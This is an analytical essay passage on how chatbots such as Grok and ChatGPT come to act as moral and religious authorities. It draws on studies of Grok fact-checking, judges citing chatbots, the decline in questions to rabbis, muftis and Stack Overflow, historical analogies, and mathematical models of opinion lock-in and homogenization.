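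The survey also asked whether chatbots are "trusted authorities to give moral advice" (the March version had "accurate moral advice"). People who agreed more strongly asked chatbots more often, and this explained part of the link between religion and asking chatbots. A general habit of seeking advice explained more of it. Religious participants also turned more often to 13 other kinds of adviser, none of them religious, so for many of them a chatbot may be one adviser among several. In the September sample, religious people's greater belief in AI's moral authority was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

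More than half of the participants were Christian, and each sample had only four Muslims and four Jews. Because the question was about moral advice, someone who regularly asks ChatGPT whether a food is halal could truthfully have answered "never". The survey is therefore weak evidence about the communities whose members most often ask for rulings.

### Why an answer reads as a ruling

Several features of a chatbot's reply encourage people to treat it as a ruling, though it is rarely presented as one. The best studied is fluency. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and they rated GPT-4's above those by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to writing style. The human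 evaluations came from undergraduates, so the comparison was not very demanding. People are also more willing to follow an artificial adviser's ethical recommendations if it seems intelligent, according to evidence from healthcare cited in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026).

Fluent writing used to be a reasonable sign that the writer had studied the subject. Someone who could write three clear paragraphs on when a severed limb counts as carrion had probably spent years studying the legal texts. A model can write equally fluent paragraphs whether or not it has the law right.

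A single verdict also makes a reply look like a ruling. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok, the network's built-in chatbot, whether something was true. Of the posts for which they could recover an answer, Grok called 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20%, and declined to give a verdict on only 2.1%. Most of these posts made factual claims, so a plain answer was often appropriate, but a mufti who followed the old advice to be reluctant to speak would decline more often.

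AI answers also lack a known author. A person who receives a psak knows which rabbi gave it and can find out whether he tends to be strict. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Without a known author, readers can't easily allow for an answer's leanings and may assume it has none.

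This apparent neutrality may be the most important feature, but it is also the hardest to measure. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, argue that Grok's answers carry authority because users see them as neutral, but they inferred this from the conversations they collected and didn't ask users. An experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), complicates this interpretation. Fact-checks by AI made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity, a rival chatbot. Grok presumably looks partisan because Elon Musk founded its developer. A halal app known to belong to one religious movement might also stop looking neutral.

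### Calling Grok into an argument

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer, usually within seconds. According to Indicator, the most common message to Grok over the next six months was "@grok is this true". Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

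People mostly call on Grok when a conversation is already under way. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 requests from the first three months and found that 79.8% were replies in existing threads. They classified 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim and 12.5% as debate, in which users challenge a view or look for supporting arguments. Their examples of debate include both "Who is right?" and a question about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer.

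*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examines 41,735 English-language interactions with Grok from August to November 2025, and classifies 21.7% as fact-checking and 12.8% as requests for opinions or advice. It also identifies ten roles that Grok plays, based on a close reading of about a thousand conversations. One is "truth arbiter", in which Grok decides a question that several users are disputing. Fact-checking was more common deep in a thread, where people are more likely to be arguing. These categories don't show how many requests were attempts to settle a dispute. But users called on Grok more than 7.1 million times in the last week of August 2025, so if even 3% of those requests were such attempts, there were over 200,000 that week.

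Some of the questions people ask AI have no factual answer. Migliarini and colleagues collected 182,707 threads and found many about national politics, wars and vaccines. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates a voter should choose based on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". A question about which of three rabbis to follow on cultivated meat would have a similar form.

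It is harder to tell whether an answer like this ends the argument. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Participants may have accepted the verdict, or they may have seen no point in arguing with a bot. Mei and colleagues also found that half of Grok's answers had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. But in a study circle, 20 people may be everyone whose opinion counts.

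Many users seem to want support for their side of an argument more than a ruling on who is right. *'Grok, is this true?'* (Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos, 2026) examined 525 replies that brought Grok into exchanges with Portuguese parties and politicians before the May 2025 election. It concluded that people used Grok mainly as a rhetorical resource, including for "argumentation by proxy". In Wack and Warren's data, an AI classifier labeled 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

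Correcting someone through Grok may also be safer than doing it directly. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the first group and none of the second. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Grok group included people who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true, which gives less offence than telling a stranger that they are wrong. If the effect is real, using Grok would appeal to a junior member of a congregation who disagrees with an elder.

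Grok usually has a weaker claim to authority than the arbitrator in Raz's example, because one party calls it in without the other's consent and neither has promised to accept the result. The losing side can also ask another bot. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both assessed, and directly contradicted each other on 13.6%.

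Someone who cites Grok only when its answer matches their own view is relying on their own judgment and isn't treating Grok as an authority. Their audience may still take the citation seriously, so an AI model could become a de facto authority in a group even if the people who quote it most are the least willing to defer to it.

### Judges who cite chatbots

A few American judges have cited chatbots in published opinions. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurance claim before a federal appeals court raised the question of whether installing a ground-level trampoline is "landscaping". The court decided the case on other grounds, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a concurrence that he had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which both answered yes. He suggested that judges might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words, alongside dictionaries and other tools.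 Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means, to see how much the answers varied.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges in the District of Columbia disagreed about the evidence against a woman who had left her dog in a hot car. The dissenting judge cited ChatGPT's answer that doing so would harm the dog, but the majority overturned her conviction.

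In these cases the chatbot's answer informed the deliberation without pre-empting it. The judges disclosed what they had asked, signed their opinions and left their colleagues free to disagree. Newsom's question also suited the tool unusually well, because the ordinary meaning of a word depends on how people use it, and a language model learns from an enormous amount of usage. The tool is less suited to the question of whether meat grown from a cell has the legal status of carrion, because the answer doesn't depend on how most people talk.

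### A screenshot in a group chat

The evidence from religious communities is anecdotal. In an opinion piece for J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, Danielle Sobkin describes a WhatsApp group in which a friend asked whether she could still walk through her hallway on the Sabbath. The lights there had just switched to motion sensors, and Jewish law restricts turning on lights on that day. Other members offered jokes and half-answers until someone posted a screenshot of a ruling, with sources, from Rebbe.io, an experimental chatbot that draws on digitised Jewish texts.

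The next day Sobkin asked her friend whether she had checked with a rabbi. She hadn't, because "The AI answer was good enough."

This is closer to pre-emption than most of what happens on X. The friend had a practical decision to make, accepted an answer and stopped looking for reasons or for anyone else's opinion. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, she might have been right to do so if the answer was more reliable than her own guess. But a rabbi could have asked whether the building had another exit and which community's customs she followed. The story is also a single account from a writer warning against this behaviour, and it doesn't include what the rest of the group thought of the ruling.

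Sobkin had already asked Rebbe.io a similar question, soon after seeing the screenshot. It replied in nine seconds with 327 words that listed several legal grounds for walking through the hallway, then advised her to consult a local Orthodox rabbi. She writes that she could have taken the reply as final if she hadn't known better. Evidently, a reply can read as a verdict even when it lists several arguments, if they all lead to "yes". If it had also given grounds for staying indoors, she would have had to weigh the two sides herself.

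## How scholars and local authorities lose their role

When Danielle Sobkin's friend accepted a chatbot's answer about her hallway lights, a rabbi received one fewer question. A single lost question hardly matters, but scholars do more with questions than answer them. If most of a congregation stopped asking, the community would lose things that no single asker would notice.

### What else a question does

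A mufti or rabbi who receives a question no book covers has to reason it through, and the written answer gives later scholars something to cite or dispute. David Lau wrote his 11-page ruling on cultivated beef for a single company, and other rabbis have been disputing its position since.

Jewish financial law gets too few cases for its rulings to be predictable. In a panel discussion on 18Forty, a Jewish podcast, Aryeh Klapper, dean of the Center for Modern Torah Leadership, described American rabbinical courts as "making it up in almost every case". Judges in a contract dispute should give the parties what they could reasonably have expected, but without earlier rulings the parties had no basis for expecting anything. The shortage of cases is much older than chatbots, and Klapper thinks AI could even relieve it. A model could invent a thousand disputes with a possible ruling for each, and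 a court could mark the rulings it would endorse, so that lawyers could predict its decisions. The worry is that other fields, such as the law of the kitchen, could become equally short of cases.

Future scholars also need questions to practise on. Klapper notes that the most sought-after rabbis are overwhelmed with repetitive questions, which AI could answer for them. But beginners learn by answering routine questions, including how to notice when one isn't routine. Ibn Abbas, for example, met the man who asked about murder and repentance in person, so he could tell that the man was angry.

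A scholar who answers a town's questions also gradually learns its customs, such as how people cook, marry and bury their dead, and may write some of them down. David Bashevkin, who hosts 18Forty, belongs to a WhatsApp group whose members put questions to the rabbi who runs it, while everyone else reads along. If a member asks ChatGPT instead, the other members learn nothing from the exchange, and the rabbi doesn't find out that anyone was worried.

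Some of the questions people ask chatbots would never have reached a scholar, though. Gil Student of the Orthodox Union, who moderated the panel, noted that some people are uncomfortable asking a rabbi anything, and AI may give them an answer they would otherwise have gone without. Student also sees AI as the latest in a long series of ways to avoid asking a rabbi, from written law codes to "Rabbi Google". If that's right, chatbots may be drawing more questions away from websites than from rabbis.

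### What the numbers show

There seems to be no public count of how many questions reached fatwa offices and rabbinic hotlines before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The nearest substitute is Google search data from Turkey. *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?* (Koru, 2026) tracks how often people there search for "caiz mi", meaning "is it religiously permitted?" They ask about shellfish, hair transplants, particular banks and cryptocurrency. The searches rose steeply from the mid-2000s and began to fall in the 2020s. Koru guesses that the questions are moving to chatbots.

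The guess may be a good one, but the chart can't confirm it. Google Trends reports a phrase's share of all searches, scaled to its peak, so the line can fall even if the number of searches doesn't. Any decline before late 2022 must have another cause. Koru has also written that Turkey is losing its faith, and people who worry less about sin would presumably search less.

Even if chatbots did replace these searches, they may not have drawn people away from local clerics. Turkey has a state religious authority, the Diyanet, which follows the Hanafi school and employs the country's official imams. Koru says it has been losing authority for at least a century. In the 1950s one religious order taught that Muslims should not pray behind its imams, and more recently YouTube preachers have drawn away much of its audience. People who searched "caiz mi" were already comparing opinions from many sites,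 including the Diyanet's and a Saudi one. Chatbots might even send some of them back to the Diyanet's position. Koru describes trying to argue two chatbots out of "the official answer", which suggests they had started with it.

Search counts can also hide a loss of readers, because Google now often places an AI-written summary above its results. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* (2026), an essay by the journalist Jerusalem Demsas, cites a Pew Research Center study from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when they saw such a summary. They ended their browsing session 26% of the time with a summary and 16% of the time without one. A Turkish user who reads the summary and stops would still count in Koru's chart, but the fatwa site would have lost a reader.

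The best-measured case of a community's public discussion shrinking is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They subtracted the change in posting on those sites from the change on Stack Overflow and attributed the difference, an estimated 16% drop in weekly posts, to ChatGPT. This estimate comes from the first version of the study, and a journal published a later version in 2024.

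*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that answers fell by 22% and questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187. These are before-and-after counts with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline. But accepted answers are closer to what a legal tradition would lose, because each one is somebody's solution to a problem, posted where others can read it.

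In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

These are shares, so they don't show that programmers now ask more advanced questions. Suppose the site used to get 100 questions a day, 15 of them advanced. If it now gets 28 a day and 15 are still advanced, the advanced share has risen to about 54%, but the number of advanced questions hasn't changed. If the actual total has fallen further than that, the number of advanced questions has fallen too.

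Han and colleagues also conclude that easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, on which AI models had plenty of training text. Their figures support this only weakly. The share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week in popular topics and 0.11 in rare ones. The decline in rare topics isn't statistically significant, but those topics have so few questions that even a real decline would be hard to detect.

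If religious questions followed the same pattern, scholars would keep the unusual cases and lose the everyday ones that beginners practise on. Three differences suggest the change would be slower. Believers cannot check a chatbot's answer as programmers can, by running the code and seeing at once whether it works. A rabbi also shares responsibility for a decision, which programmers rarely need from strangers online. Finally, Han and colleagues cite research showing no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for company, and many people go to a mosque or synagogue for the same reason.

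### Will AI restore experts or weaken them?

Commentators disagree about how AI will affect expert authority in general. The philosopher Dan Williams expects AI to strengthen it in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (dated 3 March 2026 by Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026, and quoted at length in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models are a "technocratising force" that moves it back. AI companies make money by selling expert-level answers, and false or wildly partisan answers could lose them customers and bring lawsuits. A model can also address one person's doubts, which no newspaper could do. Hvylya reports that Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative", bases it largely on personal experience with the models, and warns that experts are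 sometimes wrong.

Demsas reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who produces the answers. Social media let anyone publish, but only a few companies can afford to build leading AI models, and they hire from the same small group of researchers and train on much of the same text. People can still ask a model for the best case for any position, but Demsas argues that printing also produced books on every side while a limited number of institutions controlled what was published. She doesn't claim that the resulting shared picture will be true.

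Some evidence supports this view. For the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots using tens of thousands of survey responses about politics and society, and found that all of them nudged people away from extreme positions. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that the leading models converge on one view of reality because they learn from such similar text. Disagreements between Grok and Perplexity over posts on X showed that this convergence has limits.

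Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, expects the opposite. According to Koru, she thinks that unregulated AI is more likely to erode institutions of authority and isolate people from one another. Her 2025 NeurIPS keynote was titled *Are We Having the Wrong AI Nightmares?* (Princeton University, *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA*, 2025). As Ingram describes her argument in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, AI can cause upheaval without outperforming people, as long as it is cheap, fast and good enough. Institutions use effort as a signal, so an employer may read a carefully tailored cover letter as a sign of interest because it took time to write. When anyone can produce one in seconds, the employer relies on something else, such as the prestige of the applicant's university or a personal connection. Hartzog, in *How AI Destroys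 Institutions*, makes the related point that institutions adapt through the relationships among the people in them.

If Williams and Demsas's argument holds for religion, a Turkish believer who might have followed a YouTube preacher would instead get something close to the Diyanet's answer. But it isn't clear which experts the model would favour in a divided tradition. On cultivated meat, it might well favour the Fiqh Academy over Nahdlatul Ulama. It could also misreport the experts' views, as GPT-4o did with the fatwas on yoga.

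On Tufekci's view, the community would first lose its ways of recognising a scholar. A well-argued legal essay would no longer show that a student can reason, so a congregation choosing a rabbi might rely more on the candidate's seminary or family. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to reduce experts' power over everyone else, which in a synagogue would mean more people bringing sources that contradict the rabbi.

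These predictions are partly compatible. AI could make a national committee's opinions better known while taking away the questions that kept a village imam in practice. A community could check by counting how many people call the local scholar and how many follow positions that recognised scholars hold. If the first number falls and the second rises, both sides are partly right. If people start following rulings that no scholar ever gave, Williams and Demsas are wrong. If the calls keep coming and young scholars still learn by answering them, Tufekci's fear was misplaced, at least for that community.

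### Rabbis and the printing press

Both sides appeal to the history of printing. Tufekci recalls that many people expected the press to strengthen the Catholic Church by producing more Bibles, but Martin Luther used it to attack the Church. Demsas answers that printing also centralised culture, for example by spreading London's English at the expense of other varieties.

In 1529, about 30 years after the first press opened in Salonika, an Ottoman city with a large Jewish population, the city's rabbis forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis. Offenders faced a ban from the community. Rabbis elsewhere worried that printing spread errors, according to an essay in Sapir, a Jewish journal. Samuel Eidels, a Talmudist of the 16th and 17th centuries, noticed that readers who misunderstood a passage would "correct" it in the margin. A printer would then take the correction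 for the true text and reproduce the mistake in every copy.

Scholars also lost their near-monopoly on learning. Sapir writes that study with a recognised teacher in a *yeshiva*, a school for the Talmud, collapsed once people could learn from books, but gives no figures and doesn't tie this to Salonika. But far more people could study, and the historian David Gans, who lived through the change, wrote that without printing the Jews would have forgotten the Torah. Rabbis remained, and print spread the legal codes of a few, such as Joseph Karo, far beyond their own towns.

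That reassuring outcome may not recur with chatbots. Salonika's six rabbis could read a book before it went on sale, but nobody can check a chatbot's answers in advance, because it generates each one on request for a single reader. A mistake in a book appears in every copy, so a scholar who finds it can publish one correction that applies to all of them. The books that drew students away from the yeshiva mostly contained the words of named scholars, so students who left a teacher for a book were usually still learning from a scholar.

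### When books replaced the home

Scholars can also gain when another authority is displaced, as the family home is in *Rupture and Reconstruction*, the historian Haym Soloveitchik's 1994 essay on Orthodox Judaism. Soloveitchik argues that Jews traditionally learned religious practice by imitation, from parents, friends and the street. Mothers taught daughters to run a kosher kitchen with separate sinks, dish towels and cupboards for milk and meat, although the written law requires little of this. Other customs seemed to break the law. For some two thousand years, Jews had taken the bones out of their fish on the Sabbath, when the law forbids separating waste from food. Rabbis assumed that the practice must be right and looked for a justification, often an unconvincing one.

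The most telling case is the amount of *matzah*, or unleavened bread, that Jews eat at the Passover meal. The law requires a piece at least the size of an olive, and families knew the right amount from watching their parents. In the mid-18th century scholars noticed that this measure didn't fit the law's measures for liquids and should be about twice as big. Two of the most famous Talmudists of the age argued for the change, but nobody adopted it. Around 1940 a rabbi known as the Hazon Ish also called for roughly doubling the amount. Within a decade people had begun to follow him, and by the 1990s the larger piece was almost compulsory among younger observant Jews.

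A good textual argument had existed for two centuries, so something else must have changed. Soloveitchik argues that migration and the Holocaust had broken up the communities of Eastern Europe, and what people remembered from home no longer seemed reliable enough, so they turned to books. Handbooks on prayers, blessings and festivals sold in the thousands and presumably let people who had lost their home towns rebuild a religious life, but a custom now needed a written source to defend it.

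The essay's reliability is disputed. Soloveitchik says it contains no new facts and that its value depends on whether readers recognise their own experience in it. Goldberg, in *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"*, questions its evidence and methods. According to The Jewish Press (2022), Soloveitchik has always insisted that readers misunderstood parts of the essay.

If the account is broadly right, AI could take the same change further, as Bashevkin also expects. A model can describe a custom only if somebody wrote it down. If someone asked whether a kosher kitchen needs separate dish towels, it could correctly answer that the law doesn't require them, and a habit that mothers had passed on for generations would look like a mistake. Unlike AI answers, the handbooks came from scholars inside the community who lived by the results, and people who ate the larger piece of matzah could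 find out whose opinion they were following. AI may also change practice in the opposite direction, since the handbooks made it stricter, while GPT-4o's errors about yoga all made the rulings more lenient.

### Digests of Hindu law in British India

In 1772 Warren Hastings, the British governor of Bengal, ordered the courts to decide Hindus' disputes over inheritance, marriage and caste by Hindu law. The judges couldn't read Sanskrit, so *pandits*, scholars of the Sanskrit legal texts, sat with the courts and told them what the law was. Hastings also had eleven pandits compile a digest of the law. Nathaniel Halhed translated it into English from a Persian version as *A Code of Gentoo Laws* (1776), using an old English word for Hindu.

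British judges didn't entirely trust the pandits who advised them. William Jones, who sat on the supreme court in Calcutta, suspected pandits of inventing law when they couldn't find any. He learned Sanskrit to check them and planned a larger digest, which the pandit Jagannatha Tarkapanchanana compiled and Henry Colebrooke translated in the 1790s. In 1810 Colebrooke published translations of two treatises on inheritance, one followed in Bengal and the other in most of the rest of India, and courts came to rely heavily on them. As the judges' own decisions accumulated as precedents, the courts needed the pandits less, and in 1864 the government abolished their posts.

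Under the new system, a judge no longer depended on one adviser who might be careless or corrupt, and lawyers could look up the rule and predict the result. But a pandit could weigh conflicting texts and local usage in each case, while a court working from a translation tended to treat one passage as a fixed rule. Groups whose customs differed from the treatises had to prove those customs in court. The Privy Council in London, the highest court of appeal for British India, held in 1868 that clear proof of custom outweighs the written text, but such proof was often hard to produce.

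In Punjab, by contrast, officials wrote down the customs of villages and tribes, and an act of 1872 required courts to look first to custom in matters such as inheritance. Local custom kept its legal force, but the records relied mostly on the accounts of leading men and made flexible practices more rigid.

Of the three cases, India is the closest to AI in that outsiders used scholars' own work to build, for their own convenience, a source that could answer questions without them. But the courts could enforce their version of Hindu law, and the pandits lost their posts by government order. Nobody has to obey a chatbot, and people who gradually stop calling a mufti and turn to ChatGPT do so by choice. They could also choose to come back, if the community still has scholars with enough practice to answer them.

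## How repeated answers narrow what a community believes

As fewer people take their questions to scholars, more people get answers from the same few AI models. This could lead to *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of interpretations that a community's members hold or practise. It could also end in *lock-in*, in which one belief dominates and resists contrary evidence or argument. A community can homogenize without locking in, for example if most members came to think that cultivated meat is permitted but would change their minds on hearing a good objection.

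Most of the work on this question is theoretical. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the feedback loop between people and an AI with equations, simulates it, and looks for signs of it in real conversations.

### Counting the same opinion twice

The equations describe *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number μ, the right answer placed on a scale. In each round, every person observes μ with a random error that averages zero and has variance σ². For someone studying cultivated meat, an observation might be reading one more legal argument.

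Each person has two beliefs. The *private belief* rests only on that person's own observations. Its estimate, μ̂, is the average of those observations, and its precision after *t* rounds is *p* = *t*/σ². Precision is one divided by the variance and measures confidence here. The *aggregate belief*, with estimate ν̂ and precision *q*, also includes what the person has heard from others. Other agents see only the aggregate belief.

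A *trust matrix*, **W**, records who listens to whom. Its entry *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s confidence. A weight of 0 means that *i* ignores *j*, 1 means that *i* takes *j*'s confidence at face value, and 0.2 means that *i* treats it as a fifth as strong. In each round, every agent updates as follows:

new *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ

new ν̂ᵢ = (*p*ᵢμ̂ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼν̂ⱼ) / new *q*ᵢ

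Here Σ means adding up over all the other agents *j*. The first line adds up the confidence from every source, and the second averages the opinions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. This is the correct way to combine opinions that rest on independent evidence.

In the version with an AI, people don't talk to one another, so only two weights matter. The AI gives each person the weight λ₁, which represents how strongly the AI learns from what people write and prefer. Each person gives the AI the weight λ₂.

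The trouble is that the AI's opinion isn't independent evidence. It already contains what each person told it, but people treat it as fresh support for their view. They count their own opinion twice, the AI learns from the result, and they count it again. Qiu and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the product

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the product is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on μ. If it is greater than 1, the belief settles somewhere else with probability 1.

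Suppose 400 people use one AI, with λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.2. The product is 400 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1. To see why the threshold is 1, suppose each person starts with one unit of confidence. The AI takes 0.02 units from each of the 400 people, or 8 units in total. Each person then adds a fifth of those 8 units to their own belief. The original unit has come back as 1.6 units, although nobody has learned anything. After ten such round trips it has become about 110 units, while each person has gained only 20 observations from 20 rounds of study.

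If people trusted the AI half as much (λ₂ = 0.1), the product would be 0.8 and each echo would be weaker than the last. The original unit would never grow beyond five. People would still be overconfident, but new evidence would continue to influence them.

Qiu and colleagues regard the threshold as easy to cross. With 100 people, it is crossed when the AI's weight on each person and each person's weight on the AI both exceed 0.1. They also note that people tend to lower their trust as a group gets bigger, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. When trust varies from person to person, the product of the two weights is calculated for each person and then added up. People who write a lot online and trust chatbots would contribute most to the loop, while a village scholar who publishes nothing would contribute almost nothing.

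### How wrong would the community be?

The private estimate μ̂ is the average of a person's own observations, so by the law of large numbers it converges on μ whatever the AI does. The claim in the printed theorem that μ̂ fails to reach μ above the threshold is therefore a slip. The proof in the appendix uses the error in the aggregate belief ν̂, so the theorem seems to be meant for ν̂, for which the result makes sense.

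The theorem also doesn't determine how far from μ the belief ends up. For the 400 people above, the equations show that about 90% of the final belief rests on the first ten rounds of observations, however long everyone goes on studying. This is full lock-in, but 400 people's early errors mostly cancel out, so the permanent error would typically be only about 2% of the error in one person's single observation.

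A community could therefore get stuck on an answer that is only nearly right. The outcome is worse if the early opinions share a bias, which seems likely when a product is new and most people first read about it in the same default answer. The equations leave out this shared bias because every observation in them is independent and right on average.

They also let the AI's confidence grow without limit. A chatbot can't sound ten times more confident every few months, and people would presumably notice any attempt to do so.

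### A hundred simulated believers

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another copy played an authority. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own, and the agents then updated theirs. The agents' instructions described the authority as an expert, although the only information it received was the agents' own opinions.

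One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring when she was ill. The agents began in two camps, averaging near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. After 200 rounds they had converged around 0.9. On all four topics the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and repeated runs gave similar results.

The instructions probably account for some of this convergence. Each agent had to state its belief in fewer than ten words, could not call the issue complex, and was told "you must take a unambiguous stance". The simulation therefore could not include a believer who had concluded that the scholars differ. It shows that AI agents converge when instructed to trust an authority and pick a side, which is weak evidence about people who are free to do neither.

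### A year of ChatGPT conversations

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year through a website that relayed their messages. Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated. They used AI models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

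To measure diversity, they drew pairs of concepts at random from people's messages and checked how closely each pair was related:

Diversity = 1 − log(*E*[|*T*| / |*T*ᵤᵥ|]) / log |*T*|

Here |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |*T*ᵤᵥ| is the number on the smallest branch that contains both concepts *u* and *v*, and *E* is the average over all pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, if two random concepts always shared a branch of 1,000, as "Ramadan" and "fasting" might, the ratio would be 1,000 and diversity would be 0.5. If random pairs shared only the root of the tree, diversity would be 1.

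The first prediction was that diversity would fall over time. It fell significantly among messages to GPT-4 but rose significantly among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the statistical sense. When concepts unrelated to values were included, it fell for both models. Diversity tended to fall with use among the heaviest users and rise with use among light users, perhaps because newcomers were still discovering what ChatGPT could do.

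The second prediction was that the trend would bend downward whenever the website switched to a newly trained version. On the main measure, it did at all three switches. But on another measure, of how evenly people's messages spread over topics, the trend bent upward after one switch, though not significantly. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for the date, the language and each person's habits. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two of these results were significant, and the result on the main measure wasn't (*p* = 0.07).

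Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. With only three dates in one year, the timing could easily be a coincidence. A new version may also change what people use ChatGPT for. The bigger problem is that the study measured which subjects people brought up, and someone who asks about fewer moral subjects than last year may still hold the same moral views.

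### If there is no single right answer

In the equations, everyone ends up agreeing on the truth below the threshold and on something else above it. Assuming a single correct answer is reasonable for the boiling point of water, but there may be no value of μ that every Muslim ought to reach on whether cells for cultivated meat may come from a living animal.

The equations still make sense if μ is what members would conclude from their own reasons, meaning the texts, teachers and school of law they accept. Lock-in then means that members permanently believe something their own reasons don't support, even after further study. This is pre-emption across a whole community, and it can happen without anyone getting a fact wrong.

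Members of different schools would then have different values of μ. Qiu and colleagues don't consider this case, but it needs only a little more algebra. Write *c* for the product (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If *c* is less than 1, each person's belief settles at

(1 − *c*) × own conclusion + *c* × average conclusion of all members

For example, on a scale from 0 (forbidden) to 10 (permitted), half the members' own reasons might lead them to 2 and the other half's to 8, for an average of 5. With *c* = 0.8, the strict half ends up at 4.4 and the lenient half at 5.6. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 1.2, even though *c* is safely below the threshold of 1. At *c* = 1 or more, the gap disappears.

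Keeping *c* below 1 isn't enough for a community that wants to preserve its disagreements, because even *c* = 0.3 removes 30% of the gap. A legal ruling can't be a number like 4.4, but a drift toward the middle might closely resemble the "fine as exercise, not as worship" position that GPT-4o kept attributing to scholars who had forbidden yoga.

All this assumes that the AI gives everyone one averaged opinion. The equations do not model an AI that reports the conclusions and who holds them.

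### When people also talk to each other

Members of a real congregation argue over lunch, which might keep their beliefs from narrowing. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which people listen both to one another and to an AI that learns from their opinions. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they know. The paper examines whether the final consensus matches the plain average of everyone's starting evidence.

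Even without AI, a community's consensus usually doesn't weight each group's opinions in proportion to its size, because people mostly listen to their own group. Suppose a majority makes up two-thirds of a community, and any two members are five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. By the paper's formula, the majority's starting opinions get 76% of the weight in the final consensus, instead of the 67% that would match its size.

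Suppose the community adds an AI that draws 90% of its training weight from the majority. If everyone gives the AI a fifth of the weight in each round, and half of its answer is refreshed each time, the majority's share rises to 82% and the minority's falls from 24% to 18%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an AI makes the consensus less accurate whenever the majority's share of the training weight exceeds a threshold, which is 80% for a two-thirds majority. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely little on the AI, the extra weight helps if the two groups are moderately separated, but it can do harm if they mix freely or hardly at all.

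Speed also matters, because an AI that updates quickly reflects opinions it has only just influenced. Above a certain speed, almost no choice of training weights improves the consensus across all the communities the paper considers. Local sources improve the consensus on every topic if each one learns from the people who know its topic best and those people rely on it more than outsiders do. Replacing such sources with one global AI makes the consensus worse on at least one topic.

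This analysis can't show that AI causes homogenization, because the people in it always end up agreeing, with or without an AI. It is better read as an account of whose opinions survive. It also treats the plain average of everyone's evidence as the ideal. Few religious communities would accept that, since most think a scholar's reading should count for more than a beginner's.

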